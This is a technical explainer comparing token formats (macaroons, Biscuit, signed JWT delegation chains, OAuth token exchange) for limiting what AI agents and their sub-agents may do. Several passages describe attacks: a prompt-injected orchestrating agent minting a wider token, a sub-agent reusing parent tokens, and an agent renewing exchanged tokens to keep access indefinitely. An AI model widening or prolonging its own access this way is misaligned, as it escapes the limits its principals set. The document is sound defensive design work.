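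Their Python prototype took 16 microseconds to mint a macaroon, 55 to add a caveat and 96 to verify the result. In the Chrome browser, adding a caveat took 295 microseconds and verifying it took 359. On an image-sharing website they built, checking a macaroon with four caveats added 0.47 milliseconds to each request, and a login check through a third-party caveat added about 3 milliseconds per image.

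Speed is now a weaker reason to choose macaroons for agents. Prakash (2026) reports in *AIP* that his public-key tokens take less than a millisecond to verify, even after five delegations. In a test with working agents, his whole protocol added 0.086% to the total time, because the language model took up nearly all of it.

### What a vendor has to build

A customer can't turn an ordinary API key into a macaroon, because a server that only looks up keys wouldn't recognise the result. The vendor has to issue macaroons and program its API to check them. It could let existing customers exchange their API keys for macaroons, as Ory Talos does.

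The vendor also needs a way to get the root key from an identifier. It can store root keys in a database or encrypt each one inside its identifier, which saves the lookup. With a database, the vendor can cancel a macaroon by deleting its root key.

Then the vendor has to decide which caveats customers may use and check those caveats on every request. For the merchant's permission list, the platform would need caveats for scope, shop, order dates, returned fields and time. The limit of 20 requests would still need a counter outside the token.

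A macaroon permits everything that its caveats don't exclude, so it may permit too much when the vendor adds a feature. Suppose an agent's macaroon has only the caveat `shop = 17`. If the vendor later adds an operation that changes the shop's bank account, the old macaroon would permit it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest refusing new operations to old macaroons, or including a version number among the caveats from the start. The sub-agent's macaroon doesn't have this problem because it names the one scope it allows.

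A macaroon with no caveats permits everything, and Fly.io's *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024) advises developers never to accept one. Under that rule, the platform would have to put a first caveat, such as the merchant's account number, into the macaroon it gives the merchant's software.

### What Fly.io and PyPI learned

Fly.io, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world, replaced its OAuth tokens with macaroons because the old tokens were much too powerful. The caveats in its macaroons name an organisation, the organisation's apps and the permitted actions, such as reading or deleting. A customer who needs a token for an auditor can take an ordinary token and add a caveat that allows only reading.

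Any server that has the root key to verify a macaroon's signature can also mint new macaroons. Fly.io has thousands of servers, so it keeps the root keys in one isolated service and sends macaroons there to have their signatures checked. Other servers check the caveats, which requires no secret. According to *Operationalizing Macaroons*, by 2025 the service had about 5,000 lines of code and a database of a few dozen megabytes, and it had needed no emergency repairs for over a year.

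More than 98% of signature checks never reach the service, because other servers cache macaroons that the service has already verified. These servers can check any narrower copy by continuing the chain from the cached signature. An attacker who took over one of them could forge macaroons from that signature, but only ones no wider than the cached one.

Fly.io also uses third-party caveats to make its users' macaroons less dangerous if stolen. Each macaroon requires a discharge from the company's login service, so a thief who copies only the macaroon can't use it. This doesn't suit programs that run unattended, because they would have to store the discharge as well. Only a holder of the root key can remove caveats, so for these programs the isolated service checks that a logged-in user has authorised the request, then uses the root key to make a copy without the login caveat or the expiry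 time. Fly.io can then lock the copy to a single machine.

Fly.io found that its customers rarely narrow their own tokens, while its internal systems do so constantly. Lack of instructions may be part of the reason. In *Example of token attenuation*, a post on the company's forum, a customer wanted a token that could only list and create security certificates. The customer had found the command for adding a caveat but didn't know what to write in the caveat, and used "some-magic-incantation" as a placeholder.

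PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has used macaroons for longer. Python Insider's *PyPI now supports uploading via API token* (2019) announced tokens that let developers upload packages to all of their projects or to a single chosen one. A separate library, pypitoken, lets a developer take a token that covers all projects and narrow it to several, which PyPI's own page doesn't offer.

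PyPI checks more than a token's caveats. According to *Security Policy Flow*, from the documentation for PyPI's Warehouse software, the server first finds the token in its database and makes sure that the owner's account is active. Once it knows which project and action the request concerns, it tests the caveats, then separately checks whether the owner has permission to take that action on the project. Apart from two old functions that PyPI plans to remove, tokens work only for uploads, so even one without useful caveats can't change the owner's account settings.

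Many PyPI tokens that leak are broader than they need to be. GitGuardian decoded 3,714 of them, mostly from public GitHub pages, which required no secret because caveats are readable. Only 908, or 24%, were limited to particular projects. Another 2,444 covered every project their owner could upload to, and 339 had no real restriction. According to PyPI's records, 62 of the tokens still worked and gave access to 125 projects. PyPI then revoked them. The share of tokens limited to particular projects could be higher among all PyPI tokens, because developers who narrow their tokens may also be more careful not to leak them.

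These cases suggest that a vendor shouldn't count on people to add caveats by hand, since software can add them every time. According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, the site already gives automated build systems tokens that last 15 minutes and cover only the projects that have registered them. The merchant's software could likewise add the same caveats whenever it starts an agent.

### Who can check a macaroon

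The most serious limit is that HMAC's shared secrets "make every verifier a potential forger", as Prakash puts it.

An isolated service like Fly.io's works well for a platform that checks its own tokens, but it is less useful when an outside analytics company has to check the sub-agent's token. The platform would have to share its root key with that company or answer a query from it, which would make the company depend on the platform being online. Birgisson and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for speed and simplicity.

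### Stolen copies

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief who copies the sub-agent's macaroon can read shop 17's orders until 12:15. But the sub-agent can narrow its macaroon again before every request. It could keep s₃ secret and send a copy that expires in five seconds and covers only the dates it is requesting. If the platform logs that copy, it will be useless to anyone who reads the log after it expires. With ordinary JWTs, the issuer would have to make a new token for each request to give the same protection.

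A caveat can also require proof of possession, such as the one Birgisson and colleagues describe, which requires a message signed with a particular private key. Madden (2024) describes OAuth tokens that work as macaroons and accept `cnf`, the standard field for naming such a key, as a caveat. The signed message has to cover the request or a fresh challenge from the platform. Otherwise, a thief could copy the message along with the macaroon and reuse both. The caveat restricts only the copies that include it, so a macaroon stolen before the sub-agent added the caveat works without the private key.

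### Caveats that the vendor doesn't understand

Macaroons have no standard list of caveats. Whoever mints a macaroon decides how to interpret its caveats, according to pypitoken's documentation. The sub-agent can write `week = 202648` into its macaroon, but the platform may have no test for weeks.

In that case the platform has to refuse the request, and the verification procedure in *Macaroons* ensures that it does. The vendor lists the caveats it finds true for the request, and verification fails if the macaroon contains any first-party caveat that isn't on the list. A restriction that the vendor doesn't understand therefore blocks the agent, whereas an unrecognised claim in a JWT normally has no effect. But one spelling mistake in a caveat makes the macaroon useless, and the agent may not find out until its first request fails.

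Fly.io decided against the existing open-source macaroon format because that format treats caveats as untyped text, and the company wanted them to be unambiguous. Madden also cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Without one, an agent that deals with ten vendors would have to learn ten sets of caveats.

Some permissions are also awkward to write as restrictions. Suppose the merchant wants one macaroon to let the agent read orders in shop 17 and change orders in shop 18. All of a macaroon's caveats must hold, so separate caveats for the two shops would contradict each other and the macaroon would permit nothing. The platform would need a single caveat that lists the permitted pairs of operation and shop. Without one, the merchant could give the agent two macaroons.

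### Google DeepMind's suggestion for agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest using tokens of this kind when one AI agent delegates to another. The proposal is one paragraph in a much broader paper, which also covers how agents could choose, monitor and pay each other. These Delegation Capability Tokens would be based on macaroons or on Biscuit, a format that uses public keys. The delegating agent would wrap its credentials for a service in caveats. In the paper's example, the token gives another agent read-only access to one project's folder on Google Drive. Each later agent in the chain could add further restrictions.

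Tomašev and colleagues call this and their other protocol examples "merely illustrative". They did not build or test anything, and Prakash noted in March 2026 that they had provided no protocol or implementation for the suggestion.

The paragraph doesn't specify who would check the caveats. If the service behind the token doesn't accept macaroons, an intermediary would have to check them and hold the real credential, as a broker does. In the Google Drive example, this could be the MCP server through which the agent reaches the files. Tomašev and colleagues also want a token to become invalid if an agent tries to exceed its limits. Refusing a request doesn't invalidate the macaroon, so this would also require a record of cancelled tokens.

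Elsewhere in the paper, they ask for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. A plain macaroon can't supply one, because a caveat doesn't show who added it. The merchant's platform can read the three caveats in the sub-agent's macaroon but can't tell whether the orchestrating agent or the sub-agent set the time limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls macaroons the closest earlier work to its design, which differs by keeping the whole chain of delegators so that a policy can take them into account. A token can itself carry the record of delegation if each delegator signs its step with a private key.

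## Delegation chains signed with public keys

A macaroon works well when the same company issues and checks it. Suppose the merchant's commerce platform keeps its order data at an outside analytics company, and the sub-agent has to fetch last week's orders from there. The platform shouldn't share its root key, because the analytics company could then mint macaroons. If the platform signs tokens with a private key instead, the analytics company can check them with the public key, even while the platform is offline.

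Signatures make narrowing harder, because the orchestrating agent doesn't have the platform's private key and so can't re-sign a token after adding a limit. The designs below all solve this by having each signature cover the public key that will check the next one.

### Biscuit's throwaway keys

Biscuit is an open-source token format that began at Clever Cloud, a French hosting company. The company's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes it as the macaroon design rebuilt with public-key cryptography. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. The platform writes the first, and any holder can append another.

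Let k₀ be the platform's root private key and P₀ its public key. Leaving out some labels, a chain with two blocks works like this:

1. The platform writes the first block, b₀, and generates a fresh key pair, k₁ and P₁. It computes σ₀ = Sign(k₀, b₀ ‖ P₁) and gives the orchestrating agent b₀, P₁, σ₀ and the private key k₁.
2. The orchestrating agent writes the sub-agent's limits in a second block, b₁, and generates another pair, k₂ and P₂. It computes σ₁ = Sign(k₁, b₁ ‖ P₂). The sub-agent gets both blocks, both signatures and k₂, but not k₁.
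3. The analytics company checks σ₀ with P₀, then checks σ₁ with P₁. It also checks that the token ends with the private key that matches P₂.

If the sub-agent deletes b₁ to escape its limits, the token ends at P₁, and using it requires k₁, which the sub-agent never received. Macaroons give the same protection by replacing the old signature at each step.

A holder can also prevent anyone from appending more blocks to a Biscuit by sealing it, which means signing the finished token with the last private key and then discarding that key.

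Generating key pairs was the main drawback of public-key macaroons in 2014, but it is much faster with Ed25519, the signature method that Biscuit uses. In Prakash's test with working agents, adding a delegation to a Biscuit took 0.51 milliseconds on average.

A Biscuit is still a bearer token, because the private key k₂ travels inside it. The throwaway keys don't identify anyone, so the signatures show that some holder of the token added b₁, but not which one. To identify the signer, Biscuit has a separate kind of block, which an outside party signs with its own long-term key.

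### Rules in a small logic language

Clever Cloud found macaroon caveats awkward because every vendor had to design its own way of writing and testing them. Biscuit blocks instead use a version of Datalog, a small logic language. A fact is a statement such as `shop(17)`, and a check passes only if the verifier finds facts that satisfy it.

This makes some permissions easier to write. With macaroons, it was awkward to let one agent read orders in shop 17 and change orders in shop 18. In Biscuit, the platform could put three lines in the first block:

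```
right(17, "orders:read");
right(18, "orders:write");
check if shop($s), operation($o), right($s, $o);
```

When a request arrives, the verifier adds facts about it. For an attempt to change an order in shop 17, these would be `shop(17)` and `operation("orders:write")`. The check passes only if the same values of `$s` and `$o` satisfy all three conditions. The block has no `right` fact for shop 17 and `orders:write`, so the verifier refuses the request.

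The orchestrating agent can narrow the token for its sub-agent by appending a block with two more checks:

```
check if operation("orders:read");
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T12:15:00Z;
```

Every check in every block must pass, so a looser check in a later block has no effect. By default, a check ignores facts from later blocks, so the sub-agent can't give itself the missing permission by appending `right(17, "orders:write")`.

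Every verifier needs a Datalog engine. A hostile token could contain rules that take a very long time to evaluate, so Prakash limits evaluation to 1,000 iterations. Vendors still choose the names of their facts, so a check on `shop` always fails at a verifier that supplies `store`. A Biscuit can carry its own expiry time, but cancelling one early requires a separate record, according to *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation for Biscuit's Rust library.

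### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's draft, the source of the compact form of the subset rule, builds a chain from signed JWTs called Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs). In the newest version, from 15 June 2026, each token's `cnf` claim contains its holder's public key, so only the agent with the matching private key can use the token. To make a child token, the holder writes a new JWT with the recipient's public key in `cnf` and signs it with its own private key.

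If the merchant's platform issued AATs, the merchant's software would log in once, perhaps with the master key, and obtain a root token. It could then make a token for the orchestrating agent, which could make one for the sub-agent, without contacting the platform again. The chain might look like this:

| | Root token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Merchant's software | Orchestrating agent | Sub-agent |
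| Signer | Platform | Merchant's software | Orchestrating agent |
| Tools | `list_orders`, `update_order`, `refund_order`, `get_customer` | `list_orders` | `list_orders` |
| `shop` | any | 17 | 17 |
| `week` | any | 202645 to 202648 | 202648 |
| `page` | any | any | 1 to 10 |
| Depth and maximum depth | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Parent hash | none | hash of the root token | hash of the second token |
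| Expiry | 13:00 | 12:30 | 12:15 |

Each delegation increases the depth by one. A holder can lower the maximum depth for later tokens but can't raise it. The sub-agent's token has reached the maximum, so a verifier would refuse any token delegated from it.

Niyikiza limits the depth partly because the verifier has to trust the judgement of every agent in the chain. An agent under an attacker's control can narrow a token to suit the attacker. If a compromised orchestrating agent had the refund tool, it could make a valid token that allows a refund only on the attacker's order.

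The parent hash ties a child token to one parent. A signature shows which key made the child, but the owner of that key may hold several tokens. For example, the orchestrating agent might have one token for the weekly summary and another for a tax audit, both of which let it read shop 17's orders. Without the hash, someone could present the sub-agent's token for the summary as part of the audit. The token would permit the same requests, but the platform would record them under the wrong task, and cancelling the summary might not stop them.

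Niyikiza's first version, from March 2026, had two types of token. A delegation token let its holder make further tokens but not call tools, while an execution token let its holder do both. If a child token's type differed from its parent's, it had to be made for a different key. The merchant could have given the orchestrating agent a delegation token, which would let it hand out access to orders but not read them with the same key. But the agent could have got around this by making an execution token for a second key of its own. The June version drops the types. Any holder can call the tools in its token, and can delegate unless the token is at the maximum depth. This version recommends separate keys for planning and for calling tools but doesn't require them.

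### Limits on arguments

An AAT lists the tools that its holder may call and can restrict each tool's arguments. Niyikiza defines nine types of constraint, each with rules for what a child token may replace it with. The table leaves out a few combinations.

| Constraint | What it permits | What a child may have instead |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | one value | the same value |
| `range` | numbers between two bounds | tighter bounds, or an exact number within them |
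| `one_of` | any value on a list | a shorter list, or one exact value from it |
| `not_one_of` | any value except those on a list | a longer list of exclusions |
| `contains` | a list that includes every required item | more required items |
| `subset` | a list made up only of allowed items | fewer allowed items |
| `wildcard` | any value | any constraint |
| `all` | values that satisfy every constraint in a group | the same constraints or tighter ones, plus any others |
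| `any` | values that satisfy at least one constraint in a group | fewer constraints, or tighter ones |

If a token restricts any argument of a tool, the verifier must reject calls that contain an unlisted argument or leave out a listed one. Suppose the platform adds an `all_shops` option to `list_orders` after the merchant has issued the tokens. The sub-agent could send `shop` as 17 and set `all_shops` to true, but the verifier would reject the call because the token doesn't list `all_shops`. The rule about missing arguments matters if the platform treats a request without `shop` as a request for every shop.

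Because of this strictness, developers have to plan ahead. Once a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, its children must list exactly the same arguments. The merchant's software therefore has to list `page` in the orchestrating agent's token, with a wildcard, or the sub-agent could never get past the first 100 orders. The orchestrating agent can't later hide delivery notes by restricting a `fields` argument, because its own token doesn't list `fields`.

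The constraints cover what the caller sends, but not how the tool interprets it. A `subset` constraint could limit `fields` to the merchant's five fields, but an empty list also satisfies it, and an API might return every field when it receives an empty list. The merchant could prevent this by adding a `contains` constraint that requires the order number.

### Deciding whether one constraint is narrower

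The comparison rules sometimes reject a child credential that is narrower than its parent. If the parent permits weeks 202645 to 202648 as a range, a child can't list two of those weeks with `one_of`, because Niyikiza's rules don't allow that pair of types. The orchestrating agent would have to write a smaller range instead. These rejections are inconvenient, but avoiding them would require verifiers to make harder comparisons, which they would sometimes get wrong.

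Text patterns are one of the harder cases because a path such as `/data/../secrets` matches `/data/*` as text but can lead outside the folder. The March draft used such patterns in its examples, while the June draft has no pattern among its core types. Developers can register new types, but each needs a comparison method that always finishes, never accepts a child wider than its parent and gives the same answer in every implementation. A verifier that doesn't recognise a type must refuse the request.

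*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) also describes chains of signed tokens in which each delegation may only narrow the last, but it treats the comparison between a child token and its parent as specific to each domain. The platform and the analytics company could then disagree about whether the same child token is narrower than its parent.

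### How a verifier refuses a wider token

When the sub-agent asks for the first page of last week's orders, it sends the whole chain with the request. The analytics company checks the chain as follows:

1. It checks the root token's signature with the platform's public key and makes sure that the token hasn't expired.
2. It takes the merchant software's public key from the root token and uses it to check the second token's signature. Then it checks the depth, the expiry time and the parent hash, and compares the tools and arguments with those in the root token.
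3. It repeats these checks for the third token, with the second as the parent.
4. It compares the request with the third token. The tool is `list_orders`, the shop is 17, the week is 202648 and the page is 1, so the token permits it.
5. It checks that the sub-agent has signed this particular request.

If any check fails, the company refuses the request. It doesn't have to contact the platform at any point.

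Suppose a prompt injection leads the orchestrating agent to make a token that also covers shop 18. For `shop`, it writes `{"constraint_type": "one_of", "values": [17, 18]}`. It adds the correct parent hash and signs the token with its own key, so the signature is valid. In step 3, the company compares the new constraint with the parent's, which permits only shop 17, and rejects the chain. It would do so even if the sub-agent asked only for shop 17.

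The orchestrating agent couldn't have done this with a macaroon or a Biscuit, because their holders can only add limits. An AAT restates all of its permissions, so the subset rule holds only if every verifier makes the comparison correctly. Niyikiza acknowledges that a verifier that skips the comparison provides no containment, and says the comparison rules are the novel part of the design. An automated search found no counterexamples among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, but the formal verification was still unfinished in June.

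### Signing every request

For each call, the sub-agent provides the draft's proof of possession by signing a short statement with its private key. The statement contains the token's identifier, the tool, the exact arguments, the time and a random identifier for the statement itself.

A thief who copies both the chain and a fresh statement can repeat that one call for about a minute, because Niyikiza recommends that verifiers accept statements up to 30 seconds away from their own clock. The draft allows such repeats for read-only calls because they change nothing, though the thief would still receive the orders. For refunds and other changes, the verifier must record the identifiers it receives and refuse repeats. If several services accept the same chain, a thief could repeat a call at another service unless the services share this record or require each statement to name the service it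 is for.

The private key has to stay where the model can't read it. Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping it in a wallet, a separate signing process much like Ganesan's authenticator.

Long chains may also be too large to send in a request header. Niyikiza estimates 1 to 4 kilobytes per token, so the merchant's three tokens could take up to 12 kilobytes. Many web servers and proxies limit headers to between 4 and 8 kilobytes, so Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the body of the request. Many APIs use a GET request to list orders, and a GET request normally has no body, so the platform would have to change its API to accept AATs.

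### Can a recipient reuse a parent token?

The sub-agent presents the whole chain, so it has copies of the two wider tokens above its own. On 15 June, the day Niyikiza announced the newest draft, Madden (2026) asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list what would stop an agent from reusing them. He pointed out that adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous tag, so the recipient can't remove the caveat. The holder of an AAT removes nothing when it makes a child token, and the parent tokens remain valid.

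Niyikiza (2026) replied that each token is tied to its holder's key. The sub-agent can copy the root token but can't use it, because only the merchant's software has the matching private key. Parent tokens stay valid so that an orchestrating agent can make tokens for several sub-agents and still call tools itself. Niyikiza conceded that AATs lack the macaroon's protection against going back to a broader token. A sub-agent that steals the orchestrating agent's key has that agent's full authority until the token expires or someone revokes it.

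This explains why the sub-agent can't use a parent token on the platform. But in Madden's example, an agent sends a parent token back to the orchestrating agent, which holds the key for that token. Suppose the sub-agent attaches the token to a request for orders from a different week. If the orchestrating agent uses any token that arrives with a request, it will sign a valid call and return the orders, like the compiler in Hardy's story. It can prevent this by acting as a verifier and requiring the sub-agent to sign the request with the attached token's key, which the sub-agent doesn't have. The draft lets developers decide how tokens travel between agents, so they would have to add this check themselves.

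Madden also asked why Niyikiza didn't use HMAC macaroons. Niyikiza replied that the tokens are meant for cases where the verifier belongs to another organisation and shouldn't need a shared secret or a call to the issuer. That reason applies to the analytics company, but not to a platform that checks its own tokens.

Biscuit avoids both problems, since it uses public keys and prevents a recipient from returning to an earlier step in the chain. However, a thief can use a copied Biscuit as it is, whereas using a copied chain of AATs also requires a separate private key.

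Niyikiza promised to add a comparison with macaroons to the draft and to explain the binding of parent tokens more clearly, but had not published a later version by October 2026.

### Huawei's delegated access tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a July draft from researchers at Huawei, deals with a service that calls another service on a client's behalf. Suppose the merchant's software asks the analytics company for a report, and this time the company has to read the orders from the platform. The process would be:

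1. The merchant's software generates a key pair, called the delegation key. It sends the public key to the platform's authorization server and receives a signed delegation token that contains this key.
2. The software makes a delegated access token with fewer scopes and a shorter lifetime. It puts the delegation token inside and signs the result with its private key.
3. It sends the delegated access token to the analytics company in a header called `Delegated-Authorization`, and the company passes it on to the platform.
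4. The platform checks the authorization server's signature on the delegation token, then the software's signature, and makes sure that the new limits fall within the old ones.

The authorization server takes part only in the first step, so it receives no information about which services the merchant uses or when. Li and colleagues present this privacy as an advantage over token exchange, in which the server handles every delegation.

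Their design is looser than Niyikiza's. A delegated access token is a bearer token by default, and the draft only recommends tying it to the recipient's key. The limit on chain length is optional. Tokens can carry detailed permissions as well as scopes, but the draft has no rules for deciding if one set of these permissions is narrower than another.

A recipient might also be able to reuse the parent token. For example, the analytics company could take the delegation token out of the delegated access token and send it to the platform alone. The delegation token is a signed JWT with scopes, an audience and an expiry time, so it looks much like an ordinary access token. Li and colleagues forbid servers to accept it as one. But in their examples both kinds of token have the same type label, and JWT software normally ignores claims it doesn't recognise, including the one that holds the delegation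 key. An older server might therefore accept the delegation token and grant every scope in it.

The draft's example of a three-token chain also omits the delegation key from the middle token, so a verifier following the example would have no key for checking the last signature.

A service can publish a list of the permissions it needs for each operation, including those at other services, which could help the merchant choose scopes. The analytics company might state that its weekly report requires `orders:read` at the platform. The merchant would still have to judge whether the request is reasonable, because nobody else checks the company's list.

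### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash built and measured a working system, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), in March 2026. It has two token formats: a compact token is a signed JWT, issued to a single agent, that the agent can't narrow, and a chained token is a Biscuit in which each new block records who delegated the task, to whom, for what purpose and with which limits. An agent can't turn a compact token into a chained one, so the merchant's software must request a chained token at the start if the agent might need a helper.

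An agent's identity in AIP is either its public key or a web address where verifiers can find that key. Prakash describes each delegator as signing its block with its own key. With the throwaway keys used in ordinary Biscuit blocks, the delegation record wouldn't show that the named agent had written the block.

When the agent finishes the work, it can append a block with the work's cost and a hash of the result. The agent writes this block itself, so the contents may be false unless somebody else checks them.

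Prakash implemented both formats in Python and Rust and timed them on an Apple M3 Max computer. A compact token took up 356 bytes, and verifying it took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Chained tokens grew steadily with each delegation:

| Delegations | Size in Python | Size in Rust | Verification in Python | Verification in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
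| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

The token fits easily in a request header even after five delegations, unlike many chains of AATs. A tool call over HTTP on the same computer took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication, 0.52 with a compact token and 0.48 with a chained one. A verifier elsewhere on the internet would add network delays, but it wouldn't need to contact an authorization server.

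Prakash also tried six attacks, 100 times each, against AIP and against ordinary signed JWTs. AIP blocked all 600 attempts. The JWTs blocked four of the attacks every time: calling a tool outside the token's scope, using an expired token, using a token signed with the wrong key, and altering a token. They never stopped an agent from delegating more often than allowed or from delegating without giving a purpose.

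These results show that the software applies its rules correctly, but they are weak evidence of how well it would resist real attackers. The 600 attempts are repetitions of six attacks, and ordinary JWTs failed against two of those because JWTs have no rules about depth or purpose. An agent can also satisfy the purpose rule by writing anything in the purpose field. Prakash didn't test token theft, and he acknowledges in his threat model that a thief could use a valid token until it expires.

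AIP's spending limits have the same gap that Zhou and Zhang illustrate with two agents that each buy one item. Each child's budget must not exceed its parent's, but nobody deducts what the agents spend, so an orchestrating agent with 50 cents can give three sub-agents 50 cents each.

### Drafts and standards

None of these chain formats is an IETF standard. Niyikiza's format and the one by Li and colleagues are described in Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. Niyikiza's draft will lapse on 17 December 2026 and the other on 7 January 2027 unless they are renewed. Both list the OAuth working group on the first page, but that doesn't mean the group has adopted them. Adopted drafts have names that begin with `draft-ietf`, while these begin with `draft-niyikiza` and `draft-li`. The "Standards Track" label on Niyikiza's draft states the author's aim, not an IETF decision.

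More drafts have followed. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a header that carries a chain of narrowing steps, each of which the verifier must check. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain*, from September, takes a similar approach to Niyikiza's draft, with the stated aim that the two converge. A vendor that adopts any of these formats now will probably have to change its software later.

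Some parts are established standards, including JWTs, the `cnf` claim and the OAuth format for detailed permissions that Niyikiza uses. A vendor can combine them today, but it would have to write its own rules for comparing a child credential with its parent. AIP is a research project with open-source code, and Prakash hasn't yet tested it in a production system.

Biscuit isn't an IETF standard either, but it has a public specification and well-tested libraries in several programming languages. It is the most practical choice for a platform that wants outside companies to check narrowed tokens now. The platform would still have to agree with those companies on the names of facts, and keep the tokens short-lived because anyone who steals a copy can use it.

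## OAuth scope restriction and token exchange compared

OAuth is already widely used, unlike the chain formats. The holder of an OAuth token must ask the vendor's authorization server for a narrower one, and the server decides whether to grant it.

### Narrowing at consent and at refresh

Suppose the merchant connects the software that runs their agents to the commerce platform through OAuth. Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, sets out the usual steps:

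1. The software opens the merchant's browser at the platform's authorization server. The address includes the software's identifier and the scopes it wants.
2. The merchant logs in, and the server asks whether to grant those scopes.
3. If the merchant agrees, the server sends the browser back to the software with a single-use code, which should expire within ten minutes.
4. The software sends the code to the server and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for getting new access tokens.

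The server can grant fewer scopes than the software requests, because of the merchant's choices or its own policy, but it must then send the software a list of those it granted. If the software requests no scopes, the server either applies a default, which may be broad, or rejects the request.

The software can narrow access again when it uses the refresh token. Suppose the merchant granted `orders:read` and `customers:read`. For the weekly summary, the software can send the refresh token with `scope=orders:read` and get an access token with only that scope. Hardt forbids the server to add any scope the merchant didn't originally grant, so a refresh can't widen access.

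This narrowing applies to only one access token. If the software leaves out the scope at the next refresh, it gets both scopes back, and any replacement refresh token must have the same scopes as the old one. The agent should therefore receive the access token but never the refresh token. The software also can't specify a 15-minute lifetime, because the standard request has no field for it.

### A token exchange for the merchant's agent

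A refreshed token doesn't show that an agent is using it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines a request that can identify the agent as well as the merchant.

Suppose the software has an access token with all four scopes, valid until 13:00. At noon it asks the authorization server for a token for the orchestrating agent:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange` | Identifies the request as an exchange |
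| `subject_token` | the software's access token | Shows whose authority the agent will use |
| `subject_token_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token` | Gives the kind of token |
| `actor_token` | a signed JWT that identifies the agent | Shows who will act |
| `actor_token_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt` | Gives the kind of token |
| `audience` | `orders-api` | Names the service the agent will call |
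| `scope` | `orders:read` | Lists the permissions it needs |

The standard requires only the first three fields, plus the actor token's type if there is an actor token. The merchant's master key could also serve as the subject token, but the standard has no type for API keys, so the platform would have to define one.

Jones and colleagues require the server to validate both tokens but leave most other checks to the platform. A careful platform would:

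1. Authenticate the software. Without this check, anyone who stole the access token could trade it for others.
2. Check that both tokens are genuine and haven't expired.
3. Check that this agent may act for the merchant. The subject token can name a permitted agent in a claim called `may_act`.
4. Decide whether to issue a token for `orders-api` with `orders:read`, and for how long.

If the platform approves a 15-minute token, the response contains the token, its type, `"expires_in": 900` and, if the server changed the requested scope, the scope it granted. It usually doesn't include a refresh token. If the platform uses JWTs, the new token's claims might be:

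`{"iss": "https://auth.platform.example", "aud": "orders-api", "sub": "merchant-88", "scope": "orders:read", "exp": 1796472900, "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}}`

The `sub` claim in the new token identifies the merchant, whose authority the token carries, and `act` identifies the agent using it. The exchange doesn't revoke the original token, so the software still has to keep the original away from the agent.

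The software should request a separate token for each service, because "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) treats a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every scope at every service. If the agent needs to read orders at the platform and write reports at the analytics company, a request for a single token would also request permission to write reports at the platform.

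### Delegation and impersonation

In the exchange above, the agent acts for the merchant under its own name, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. If the software leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation. The new token names only the merchant, so the orders service can't tell the agent's requests from the merchant's. An impersonation token can be just as narrow and short-lived, but if a refund goes wrong, the platform's logs may not show which agent issued it.

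Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the server may still omit `act`. The response has no field that shows whether the token includes `act`, and the software can't check by reading the token if it is a random string.

### Whether the new token has to be narrower

Hardt's "The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" forbids a client from requesting extra scopes when it refreshes a token, but "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange", by Jones and colleagues, has no equivalent rule. It says that the new token might have a narrower scope, and suggests limiting scopes and lifetimes to protect against abuse. Whether the new token is actually narrower depends on the server's policy.

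Two of the standard's examples break the subset rule because the new token outlasts the original. In both, the new token lasts an hour, but the original has just under ten minutes left in the first example and 50 seconds in the second. Neither request specifies any scopes, and each new token has all the scopes of the original.

If the merchant's platform followed these examples and accepted requests from the agent, the agent could trade its 15-minute token for a one-hour token. It could then keep its access indefinitely by trading each new token before it expired.

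A universal rule would be hard to write because a server may exchange a token for one used at a service with different scopes. There is no general way to tell whether `reports:view` at the analytics company is narrower than `orders:read` at the platform, so each platform has to write its own rules. Authlete, which makes OAuth server software, warns in its *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard leaves out details needed for secure exchange.

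For safe exchanges within one platform, the server should refuse any scope that the subject token lacks, make the new token expire no later than the old one, and reject requests that name no scopes. The merchant can't tell from a token whether the platform enforces these rules, so they have to check the documentation.

### The record of earlier agents

Suppose the orchestrating agent now exchanges its own token for one for the sub-agent that fetches the orders. The server can place the earlier agent inside the new `act` claim:

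`"act": {"sub": "order-reader", "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}}`

The outer name is the current actor, and the inner names are earlier actors. Jones and colleagues describe the earlier actors as "informational only" and forbid services to use them in access decisions. Even if the merchant learns that an attacker controls the orchestrating agent, the orders service would violate the standard if it refused the sub-agent's token because that agent is the inner name.

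The inner entries identify agents but don't include their scopes or expiry times, so the orders service can't compare the sub-agent's permissions with the orchestrating agent's. With Niyikiza's tokens, the service receives the whole chain and can make that comparison.

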